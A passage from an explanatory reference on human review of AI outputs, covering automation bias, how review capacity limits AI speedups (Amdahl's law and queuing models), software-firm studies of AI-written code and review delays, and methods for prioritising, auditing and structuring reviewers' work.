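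Removing all responsibility from reviewers would probably make matters worse. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An organisation that fails a comprehension audit has to pause its release, but the rules forbid it to punish the individuals who attended. An organisation could treat missed planted errors the same way, since reviewers who fear punishment may start to reject too much.

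The best reply to Green is that people do catch an algorithm's errors under some conditions. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers had their own information from the call and official records. They didn't catch every error, and this is one office, but the finding contradicts any general claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

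Green's own proposal allows for this reply. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. Defenders of human review could accept the demand for evidence, and seeded errors are one way to provide it.

The harder disagreement is about what would happen without the reviewer. Suppose a benefits office makes mistakes in 3% of its decisions, and an AI system would make them in 5%. The office expects a reviewer to catch 90% of the AI's errors, which would leave an error rate of 0.5%, but the reviewer catches only 30%, which leaves 3.5%. If the office would have installed the system anyway, even this weak review helps by cutting the error rate from 5% to 3.5%. If the office would otherwise have kept its old procedure, its misplaced confidence in the reviewer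 has raised the error rate from 3% to 3.5%.

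## How review capacity limits the speed gained

A review that catches errors takes time, and a faster AI system doesn't shorten it. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours to do and another two to review. Even if AI did the work instantly, the job would take two hours instead of ten, so it would be at most five times faster. A system that worked 100 times faster than a person would make the job 4.8 times faster, and one that worked 1,000 times faster would make it 4.98 times faster.

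The maximum speedup is lower if AI work takes longer to review than human work. If review takes three hours, the job can become at most 3.3 times faster. If someone also spends half an hour writing instructions for the AI, the maximum falls to 2.9 times.

### The most that AI can save

Lijo states the general rule, which holds however often the AI errs:

greatest speedup = time without AI / (time to instruct the AI + time to wait for it + time to check)

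This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much one faster component can speed up a whole system. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who said that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation by hand typically takes three to four times as long as generating it. At that ratio, even if the AI generated the implementation instantly, the two steps together would take only 20% to 25% less time.

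OpenAI announced that the best models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test "roughly 100x faster" than experts, but that figure leaves out the time needed to check the output. Lijo calculates from GDPval's numbers that if an expert reviews every output, GPT-5 can speed up the work by at most 3.6 times, because reviewing takes about 28% of the time an expert would need to do the task by hand.

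To reach 3.6, every output would have to pass. The GDPval paper puts the speedup at only 1.12 to 1.39 once the expert also redoes the work that fails. If the expert redoes a failed task from scratch, and a share *f* of outputs fail, the speedup is

1/(0.28 + f)

If 10% of the outputs fail, the work goes 2.6 times faster, and if 30% fail, it goes 1.7 times faster. If 72% fail, the expert saves no time. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer models should fail less often, which would bring the actual speedup closer to the ceiling of 3.6 times. To go beyond that on these tasks, the expert would have to review faster or leave some outputs unreviewed.

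These calculations are for a single job, but a whole team's gain also depends on how many people can review. For example, a team might have ten people who each work eight hours a day on jobs like the one above. Eight of them do the work and two review it, so the team finishes eight jobs a day. If AI takes over the work and all ten people can review, they finish 40 jobs a day, five times as many as before. If only the original two know enough to review properly, the team still finishes eight, because its review capacity, the number of outputs its reviewers can properly check in a given time, hasn't changed.

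### When outputs queue

Reviewers can fall behind well before they run out of capacity, because work doesn't arrive evenly. Suppose a reviewer can check two outputs an hour on average. If 1.4 arrive each hour, each takes an average of 1.7 hours to clear, including waiting time. At 1.9 an hour, which is still within the reviewer's capacity, the average rises to 10 hours.

The standard model of a queue with one server gives these figures. If λ (lambda) outputs arrive each hour and the reviewer can check μ (mu) an hour, then

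average time to clear an output = 1/(μ − λ)

share cleared within *t* hours = 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clear | Cleared within two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.4 | 70% | 1.7 hours | 70% |
| 1.7 | 85% | 3.3 hours | 45% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 hours | 18% |

Going from 1.4 to 1.9 arrivals adds 36% more work but makes each output take six times as long, because a reviewer can't save up idle time. When four outputs arrive together after an idle hour, three still have to wait. A reviewer who is busy 70% of the time soon clears such a backlog, but one who is busy 95% of the time has hardly any spare time to clear it before the next batch arrives.

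For a decision with a deadline, the last column matters more than the average. A team that promises an answer within two hours would meet that deadline for 70% of outputs at the lower rate and less than 20% at the higher rate.

The formulas assume that there is one reviewer, that outputs arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the reviewer takes them in order. They also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly half an hour, the average at 1.9 arrivals an hour would fall from 10 hours to just over 5. The figures are long-run averages. At 1.9 arrivals an hour, a queue that starts empty needs weeks of steady work to reach that average, so a short burst causes shorter delays than the table shows. Above two arrivals an hour, there is no long-run average because the queue keeps growing.

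Under Little's law, another result from queuing theory, the average number of outputs waiting or under review equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time from arrival to the end of review. If 1.9 outputs arrive an hour and each takes an average of 10 hours, that number is 19. An extra minute spent reviewing one output delays all those behind it, which is a reason to spend less time on each than if it were the only one.

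DX, a company that studies how software teams work, applied Little's law to pull requests. It found that organisations that merge many pull requests are highly sensitive to how long each one takes, but it found no meaningful relationship for organisations that merge few. Both findings fit the model, since a delay in review matters little when reviewers have time to spare.

### What happened in software firms

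Software firms adopted AI early and keep detailed records, so they provide the best evidence of how much of the speed gained remains after review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matthe activity of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compares how their activity changed. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

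| Measure of activity | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

180% more commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This measures how easily AI output can replace human effort at the next stage, with 0 meaning not at all.

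An elasticity that low implies steeply diminishing returns. As an illustration, suppose that code and human effort count equally at some stage and that human effort stays the same. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *x*, the output of that stage is multiplied by

(½x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, tripling it raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise output by 26%.

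Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work because a developer can put any number of changes into one release. If releases have become larger, the 30% figure understates the gain. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, with no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months. MIT Sloan likewise reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Limited review capacity cannot explain why use did not rise with the number of new apps. People may not want the extra apps, or may not have found them yet.

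*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows pull requests through the companies that produced them to find out where the extra code gets stuck. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 4 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms took different amounts of time to approve and buy AI tools, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had just adopted them with firms that hadn't yet.

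After firms adopted AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks they finished didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also looked for signs that the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain, and found none.

The delay was in review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica article reporting that pull requests took 49% longer to get from submission to merging, reviewers left 35% more comments on each, and the share they sent back for changes nearly doubled.

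*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the main figures from a revision dated November 14, which covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026.

| Change after firms adopted AI agents | August version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +14% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% (to merging) | +56% (to approval) |
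| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The November estimate for finished tasks is above the August version's upper limit of 12%. The later data include five more months and newer tools, so firms may have started to turn more of the extra code into finished work. Even so, finished tasks rose less than half as much as pull requests.

According to Woodruff, pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the active review then took 59% longer. More code alone would lengthen the wait, but the reviews may also have taken longer because AI-written code is harder to review. A practitioner in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* observed that an AI model writes code from vague requests that an experienced engineer would question, so a poor specification leads directly to poor code. The reviewer is then the first person to notice that the request made no sense.

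AI has so far taken over little of the code review at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. By March 2026, 80% of those firms used some form of AI code review, but Slashdot reports that AI wrote only 23% of all review comments.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

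The company reached its target in the tenth month. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. Developers showed little sign of gaming the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

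Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, because the company also had more developers. Over the same period, the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
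| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these shares don't show how much the numbers changed. Pull requests without any human review increased about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of one 3.1 times as large. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. So reviewers gave AI-written changes slightly more attention than other changes made around the same time, even as the share of all changes that received a written comment fell by almost half.

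### Slower or thinner

Reviewers who receive more work than they can check must either let outputs wait longer or spend less time on each. Spending less time is tempting because it can greatly reduce delays. In the queue model, when 1.9 outputs arrive an hour and each review takes 30 minutes, an output takes an average of 10 hours from arrival to the end of its review. If the reviewer cuts each review to 24 minutes, the average falls to 1.7 hours.

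Those six minutes do little harm at first. Suppose that 10% of outputs contain an error and that a 30-minute review is twice as long as the mean time needed to find one. The reviewer then catches 86% of errors, according to the earlier search formula. The table shows what happens if more outputs arrive and the reviewer shortens each review just enough to keep the average time to clear an output at 1.7 hours.

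| Arrivals per hour | Minutes per review | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 30 | 86% | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 24 | 80% | 3.8 |
| 2.8 | 18 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 4.2 | 12.5 | 57% | 18 |

When output triples, the number of escaped errors rises almost tenfold, because there are three times as many errors and the reviewer misses about three times as large a share of them. Nobody outside the team would notice a delay. If the reviewer instead kept spending 30 minutes on each output, the catch rate would stay at 86%, but at 2.8 arrivals an hour the backlog would grow by more than six outputs each eight-hour day.

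Most of the firms that Chen and Stratton studied seem to have accepted slower review. Their reviewers wrote more comments per pull request, and probably more per line of code, since pull requests became only slightly larger. At the company with the target, much of the review became less thorough. The difference may come from what each company measured. The chief technology officer had named merged pull requests as the measure of success, so engineers would have had a reason to approve requests without comment rather than let the queue grow. However, this is only one company, and Chen and Stratton's average covers hundreds of firms, so review could also have become less thorough at many of those.

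Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the November revision, because the typical firm in the data read more carefully. Woodruff now attributes the gap between 36% more pull requests and 14% more finished tasks to reviewers catching poor work and sending it back. That probably explains some of the gap. But requests for changes could also have risen because reviewers have become more suspicious and send back more sound work, and the number of requests alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Some of the gap may also come from developers splitting a task into more pull requests than before.

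A team can also refuse the extra work. *The Final Bottleneck* describes how the open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from everyone except trusted contributors, and sometimes stops accepting contributions for a while. This keeps the queue short without making reviews less thorough, but the project loses good contributions from strangers that nobody has looked at. In this reference's terms, these are false rejections. A volunteer project can tolerate that loss more easily than a hospital or a bank whose staff need an answer.

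### Whether quality held

He and colleagues found little sign of the drop in code quality that would be expected if review thinned so much at the company with the target. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to start work on a new feature as to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's November revision also found no significant change in bug reports per developer, though the estimate was a slight decrease.

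This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but the revert rate is too crude a measure to rule out a smaller decline. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of pull requests are faulty, that reviews with written comments catch half of these, and that other reviews catch none. When the share with written comments falls from 39% to 21%, the share of pull requests with an error that review missed rises from 8.1% to 9.0%. If developers revert one in ten of those pull requests, the revert rate rises from about 0.8% to 0.9%. Such a small change would be easy to miss among everything else that changed at the company in those two years.

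With 3.1 times as many pull requests, almost three and a half times as many errors would escape review and end up in the company's product, even though the revert rate had barely changed. The total number of errors may matter more to customers than the rate.

Reverts also reflect only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. Developers often correct a mistake with a new change instead. An error that loses a few records a month may go unnoticed for a year, particularly if fewer people have read the code. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. They also suspect the company may apply its AI label to safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

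Bug reports have similar problems. Woodruff notes that they are very different from a count of outages, and that firms that pay to analyse their engineers' work are probably more disciplined than most. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed did mention outages caused by AI-written changes. The company then began to require a senior engineer's approval for all AI-written code. That rule makes review stricter but concentrates the work on senior engineers, who have the least time for it.

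The stable figures may also have innocent explanations. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The automated reviewers at He and colleagues' company, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, may have caught many of the mistakes people used to catch. Or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much, in which case the company saved its reviewers' time and lost little. The company could test these explanations by planting known errors in changes that take each route and comparing the catch rates.

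### Why review capacity grows slowly

Firms have tried to ease this limit by adding reviewers. In the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14% after firms adopted AI agents. In the November revision, according to Woodruff, firms cut labour on writing code by an estimated 23% and increased labour on review by 43%. These firms could move people from writing to review because their programmers already knew the code.

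Reviewers who already know the code are hard to hire. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 83% of the reviews in the data. An experienced programmer from outside can spot an obvious mistake on the first day, but needs much longer to learn that another team's software depends on a field that a proposed change would remove. Epidemiologists and lawyers who review AI output also have to know both their discipline and the particular case.

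For the same reason, the number of reviewers overstates a team's capacity. Imagine two reviewers who can each check two changes an hour. One knows the payment system and receives 1.9 changes an hour, while the other knows the website and receives 0.9. On average they are busy only 70% of the time, but a payment change takes an average of 10 hours to clear, while a website change takes less than one. If both reviewers knew both systems and shared one queue, the average for all changes would fall from about seven hours to one.

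Adding reviewers can temporarily reduce capacity, because experienced reviewers have to train them. Suppose a team of ten reviewers can check 20 outputs an hour and receives 17. If two of them resign, the rest can check only 16, and the queue grows by one an hour. The team hires two replacements, and training each of them takes a quarter of an experienced reviewer's time. Until the new reviewers can work on their own, the team can check only 15 outputs an hour, and the queue grows by two an hour.

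Overload makes resignations more likely. Tate and Yang, who held an industry panel in New Zealand and spoke with organisations that use generative AI, report that expert reviewers there suffer from burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover, and that managers now expect people to finish in hours what used to take days or weeks. Their article is a commentary and includes no count of how many organisations or reviewers had these problems. If the pattern is common, overload and resignations could reinforce each other, because each expert who leaves increases the load on those who remain.

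Some employers are also cutting the staff they draw reviewers from. A senior manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang that the company wanted to use AI to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the remaining engineers have to review as much code as the whole team did, each will have four times as much to review, and more if AI increases the total. Tate and Yang also point out that junior staff are losing their jobs or not finding any, and ask where the next generation of expert reviewers will come from. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, but may not run short of people who can judge the AI's work until years later.

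Chen and Stratton have estimated how much slow review could limit software output over a longer period. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, firms' output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341%. Woodruff worries about how executives will respond to the gap between these figures. They could invest in smaller changes and better tests, or raise the limit below which software approves changes automatically. Either would reduce the time to approval, and a company that tracks only that time couldn't tell whether anyone still understood the code.

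## Getting more from the same reviewers

It takes years to train someone well enough to review the work, so most organisations must face an emergency with the reviewers they already have. Organisations can still choose what those reviewers check, what they see first and what help they get. They have to make some of these choices before an emergency starts.

### Before the emergency

An analysis plan written before a decision becomes urgent settles which data to use, how to define the result, which method to run and what result would change the decision, so an AI agent doesn't have to make those choices under pressure. In the earlier outbreak example, the hospitals could have written a plan that excluded the five most recent days of case counts. The reviewer would then mainly have to check that the agent followed the plan and that the data looked normal.

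A plan can be wrong for the event it is used for. If clinics have switched to a new test, a forecast that follows the old rules may be badly off and still look authorised. Someone therefore needs the power to depart from the plan, and should record the reason. The evidence for plans is indirect, because the experiments with thousands of AI-run analyses showed how far defensible choices can move a result, not how much reviewing time a plan saves.

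Replaying a past case under a time limit tests the tools as well as the people. A team might discover that the agent can't reach the hospital admissions data, or that the only person who understands the model is on leave.

The team should also agree who may approve what. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently. When asked who is accountable if one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and software merges it, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

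In an emergency, doubt about who can approve an output causes delay. A one-page list can remove that doubt by naming an approver and a stand-in for each kind of output, along with what happens if neither answers. The list does harm if it names stand-ins only because they are available, since a stand-in who can't judge the output will approve it without a real check.

### Earning the right to skip review

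Under the search model, a reviewer should check nothing if the AI errs less often than a certain threshold. To use that rule, an organisation has to show that the error rate really is so low. Lijo gives the standard calculation. If the true error rate were *x*, the chance of finding no errors in *k* randomly chosen outputs would be (1 − x)^k. When that chance falls to 5%, an unbroken run of sound outputs shows at 95% confidence that the error rate is below *x*. The number of clean audits this takes is

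k = ln 20/(−ln(1 − x)) ≈ 3/x

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 hours |

Good systems often fail this test. One that errs in 0.5% of outputs has only a 22% chance of showing no errors in 299 audits. An organisation that wants to allow for one error needs a sample of about 470 to support the same 1% limit. It should choose the sample size before it starts, because otherwise it may keep auditing until it gets a result it likes.

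Auditors miss errors too. If they catch only 80% of them, 299 clean audits show that the error rate is below 1.25% rather than below 1%. Routine reviews can count as audits if they are thorough, but a hurried approval is weak evidence that the output was sound.

Lijo limits the result to the kind of task that people audited, which is a serious restriction in a crisis. Imagine that the hospitals audit 299 outbreak forecasts in quiet weeks, when laboratories report every case within a day, and find no errors. In a real outbreak the laboratories fall behind, and the agent mistakes the missing reports for a decline. The audits included no cases like this, so they put no upper limit on the agent's error rate in such cases. The result also no longer applies when the hospitals adopt a new version of the model or a new source of data, or when an attacker looks for inputs that a random sample missed.

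Replaying old emergencies helps, but few organisations have enough of them. Twenty replays without an error show only that the error rate in emergencies is below 14%. Most organisations will therefore let AI analyses skip review only for routine work, and will withdraw that permission when conditions change. This at least frees reviewers for emergencies.

Keeping people alert below the threshold is also expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and costlier to motivate people to oversee it. One reason is that reviewers have to check more outputs for each error. If a check takes ten minutes and one output in ten is faulty, a reviewer works 100 minutes for each error there is to find. If one in a thousand is faulty, that rises to 10,000 minutes, so a reward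 for each error caught would have to be 100 times as large to justify the same effort. Asking reviewers to audit a random sample periodically is more realistic than asking for constant attention.

### Sorting by stakes

Most queues contain a few outputs that could do great harm and many that couldn't. Suppose a team has 600 minutes to review 200 outputs. Twenty of them each have a 5% chance of containing an error that would do 600 units of harm. The other 180 each have a 1% chance of containing one that would do 30 units. Finding an existing error takes 5 minutes on average, as in the earlier examples.

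| Plan | Minutes on each of the 20 | Minutes on each of the 180 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 654 |
| Equal time | 3 | 3 | 359 |
| All the time on the 20 | 30 | 0 | 55.5 |
| Best possible split | 23.7 | 0.7 | 52 |

Spending all the review time on the twenty outputs cuts the expected loss by 85% compared with giving every output equal time, with no extra work. The mathematically best split is hardly better, and 42 seconds is barely long enough to open a file. To decide what to check next, the reviewer can compare the value of the first minute spent on each output. This is roughly the output's error rate times the harm an error would do, divided by the mean time to find an error. Here that value is 6 for each of the twenty and 0.06 for each of the others.

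The team may not need the whole 600 minutes. If losses are measured in minutes of someone's time and repairs take no time, the best plan under the search model is to spend about 9 minutes on each of the twenty and none on the rest, for a total of three hours. The expected loss from escaped errors rises to 154 minutes, but the team saves seven hours of review.

Sorting creates a new kind of error, because an output wrongly placed among the 180 gets no review. If two of the twenty change places with two of the 180, the expected loss roughly doubles, from 55.5 to about 115. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 180 to check whether it belongs there would take an hour. That leaves 27 minutes for each of the twenty, which raises the expected loss by only about 1.

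Whoever sorts the outputs needs to know what each one can affect. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far the damage from a change could spread. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structures and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. A fixed list like this is crude, but people can apply it in seconds and can't easily argue for exceptions.

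### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may only adjust it instead of forming a separate view. The obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own judgement before they see it.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half first saw a fictitious AI system's rating, which they could confirm or change, and then gave their own judgement. The other half judged first and saw the AI's rating afterwards. In the third case, the AI's rating contradicted the witnesses.

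Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's wrong rating, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. Most of this advantage disappeared after the first group saw the rating. At that stage, 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 32 ended up at "medium". The wrong advice mostly made them unsure, which under a deadline could cause a delay rather than an error.

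A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, gave a similar result. When the AI was wrong in three cases, 31.3% of those who judged first answered all three correctly with the AI's rating visible, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Other studies are more favourable. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people had to choose healthier substitutes for meals. Those who decided before seeing wrong AI advice followed it less often and did better. In a study by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

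Judging before seeing the AI's answer also takes time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, hurried participants were significantly faster when the AI's answer came first, often with no loss of accuracy. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that methods requiring people to think before they see the AI's advice reduce over-reliance, but people like these methods less, and some of the methods take longer.

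The more dependable benefit may be the record of the first answer, which shows where the person and the AI disagree. The first answer shouldn't automatically replace the final one. In the first experiment, people's first answers were more accurate than their final ones when the AI was wrong. But in the two cases where the AI was right, only 35.1% of people who hadn't yet seen its rating judged both correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who had. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting a person decide, using AI for a second opinion, and asking another person or a committee to settle disagreements. That is too much work for 200 outputs, but it may suit the twenty that matter most. The first judgement can also be rough. The outbreak reviewer could write down a hand-calculated trend before opening the agent's forecast, then look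 into any large gap between the two.

### Written reasons and quick checks

Many AI systems explain their recommendations in fluent prose, partly to help people oversee them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, tested whether such explanations help. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. Some reviewers saw no AI advice, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

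In Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, screeners agreed with the AI's recommendation about 75% of the time when they saw it, with or without reasons, compared with 54% when they didn't. When the AI recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners who saw its reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. Screeners who clicked through the AI's advice on these criteria more thoroughly also overruled it more often, especially when it came with reasons, perhaps because the reasons gave them a claim to look up.

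Following the advice more closely didn't improve the decisions. The revised paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that AI advice improved screening with or without reasons, but that adding reasons brought no further gain. In the newest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Screeners who saw the reasons rejected more of the entries that an expert panel would have kept, because they overruled fewer of the AI's mistaken rejections. The panel's view is only a benchmark, since nobody yet knows which entries would have succeeded.

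Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment where 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations made the students more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

But an explanation can help people find errors if they can test it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help on abstract visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of every ten questions, and each row in the table covers 20 people.

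| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
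| Logic questions | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanation answered 72.5% of the logic questions correctly and were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the explanation corrected the AI least often, although the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In a further test with 27 people, seeing the AI's explanation of a visual puzzle made them more confident than seeing its answer alone, but no more accurate.

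SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) suggests a reason for the contrast. Someone told that an argument confuses correlation with cause can check the passage, but an explanation of a visual pattern is much harder to compare with the picture. This remains a guess, because the experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks, but it is consistent with earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In five studies with 731 participants, they found that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. They suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make the AI's answer easier to check.

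*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, also suggests giving reviewers evidence rather than the AI's arguments. Written reasoning from the AI significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages did not.

An organisation should therefore have its AI tools provide evidence that a reviewer can check in seconds. A figure can link to the line of the accounts it came from, and a forecast can show yesterday's data file beside today's. If this halves the time it takes to find an error, the team with 200 outputs can review the twenty important ones in 300 minutes instead of 600 and still catch the same share of errors. Reviewers can't use links to find what the AI left out, and they still have to follow some of them, because a link to a page that doesn't support the claim looks the same as one that does.

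### AI as the first reviewer

An AI reviewer can read every output in a queue, including the 180 that people would skip. At the software company that doubled its output, AI reviews came to cover 84% of pull requests. The benefit of AI review depends on what the AI catches and whether a person would have caught it anyway.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) reports a test with 145 errors planted in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each error contradicted something else in the same paper. Two AI models found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2% when one added sentence told them to cross-check numbers, figures and tables.

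In papers supplied without figures, Pixtral-Large found 36% of contradictory numbers and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither model detected when someone had reversed a trend. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. The models also gave rejected papers about the same scores as accepted ones, so a manager couldn't have used those scores to sort the queue.

Both are older open-weight models, and the best current systems probably do much better. In Lijo's experiment, a newer model that could look up the original accounts caught every planted error when it was told that errors were common. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred feedback written by Claude to reports by paid experts, and that former journal editors also favoured the AI's feedback. Neither preference measures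 how many errors the feedback would catch. An organisation has to plant errors in its own work to measure that, and it should include the cross-checking instruction in the test because adding it takes almost no effort.

Two reviewers catch more errors together than either would alone only if they miss different errors. In the table, which uses invented figures, a person working alone catches 70% of errors and the AI reviewer catches 60%.

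| Arrangement | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 30 |
| AI first; the person still catches 70% of what it missed | 12 |
| AI first; the person catches 40% of what it missed, because both find the same errors hard | 24 |
| AI first; the person catches 20% of what it missed, because they also check less | 32 |

In the last row, adding an AI reviewer makes the result worse. This is a form of automation bias, which a report of "no problems found" makes more likely.

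Blind spots are more likely to overlap when one AI system checks another. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three AI judges assessed explanations of software failures. They agreed almost unanimously on most criteria and passed more explanations than human judges did. They also agreed well with people on cause and remedy, so their unanimity wasn't necessarily a mistake. But because they agreed so closely, three votes from AI judges may contain little more information than one.

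The same problem can arise between a person and an AI system. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research showing that people can mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion and make worse decisions as a result. This can happen whenever the person and the AI have relied on the same record.

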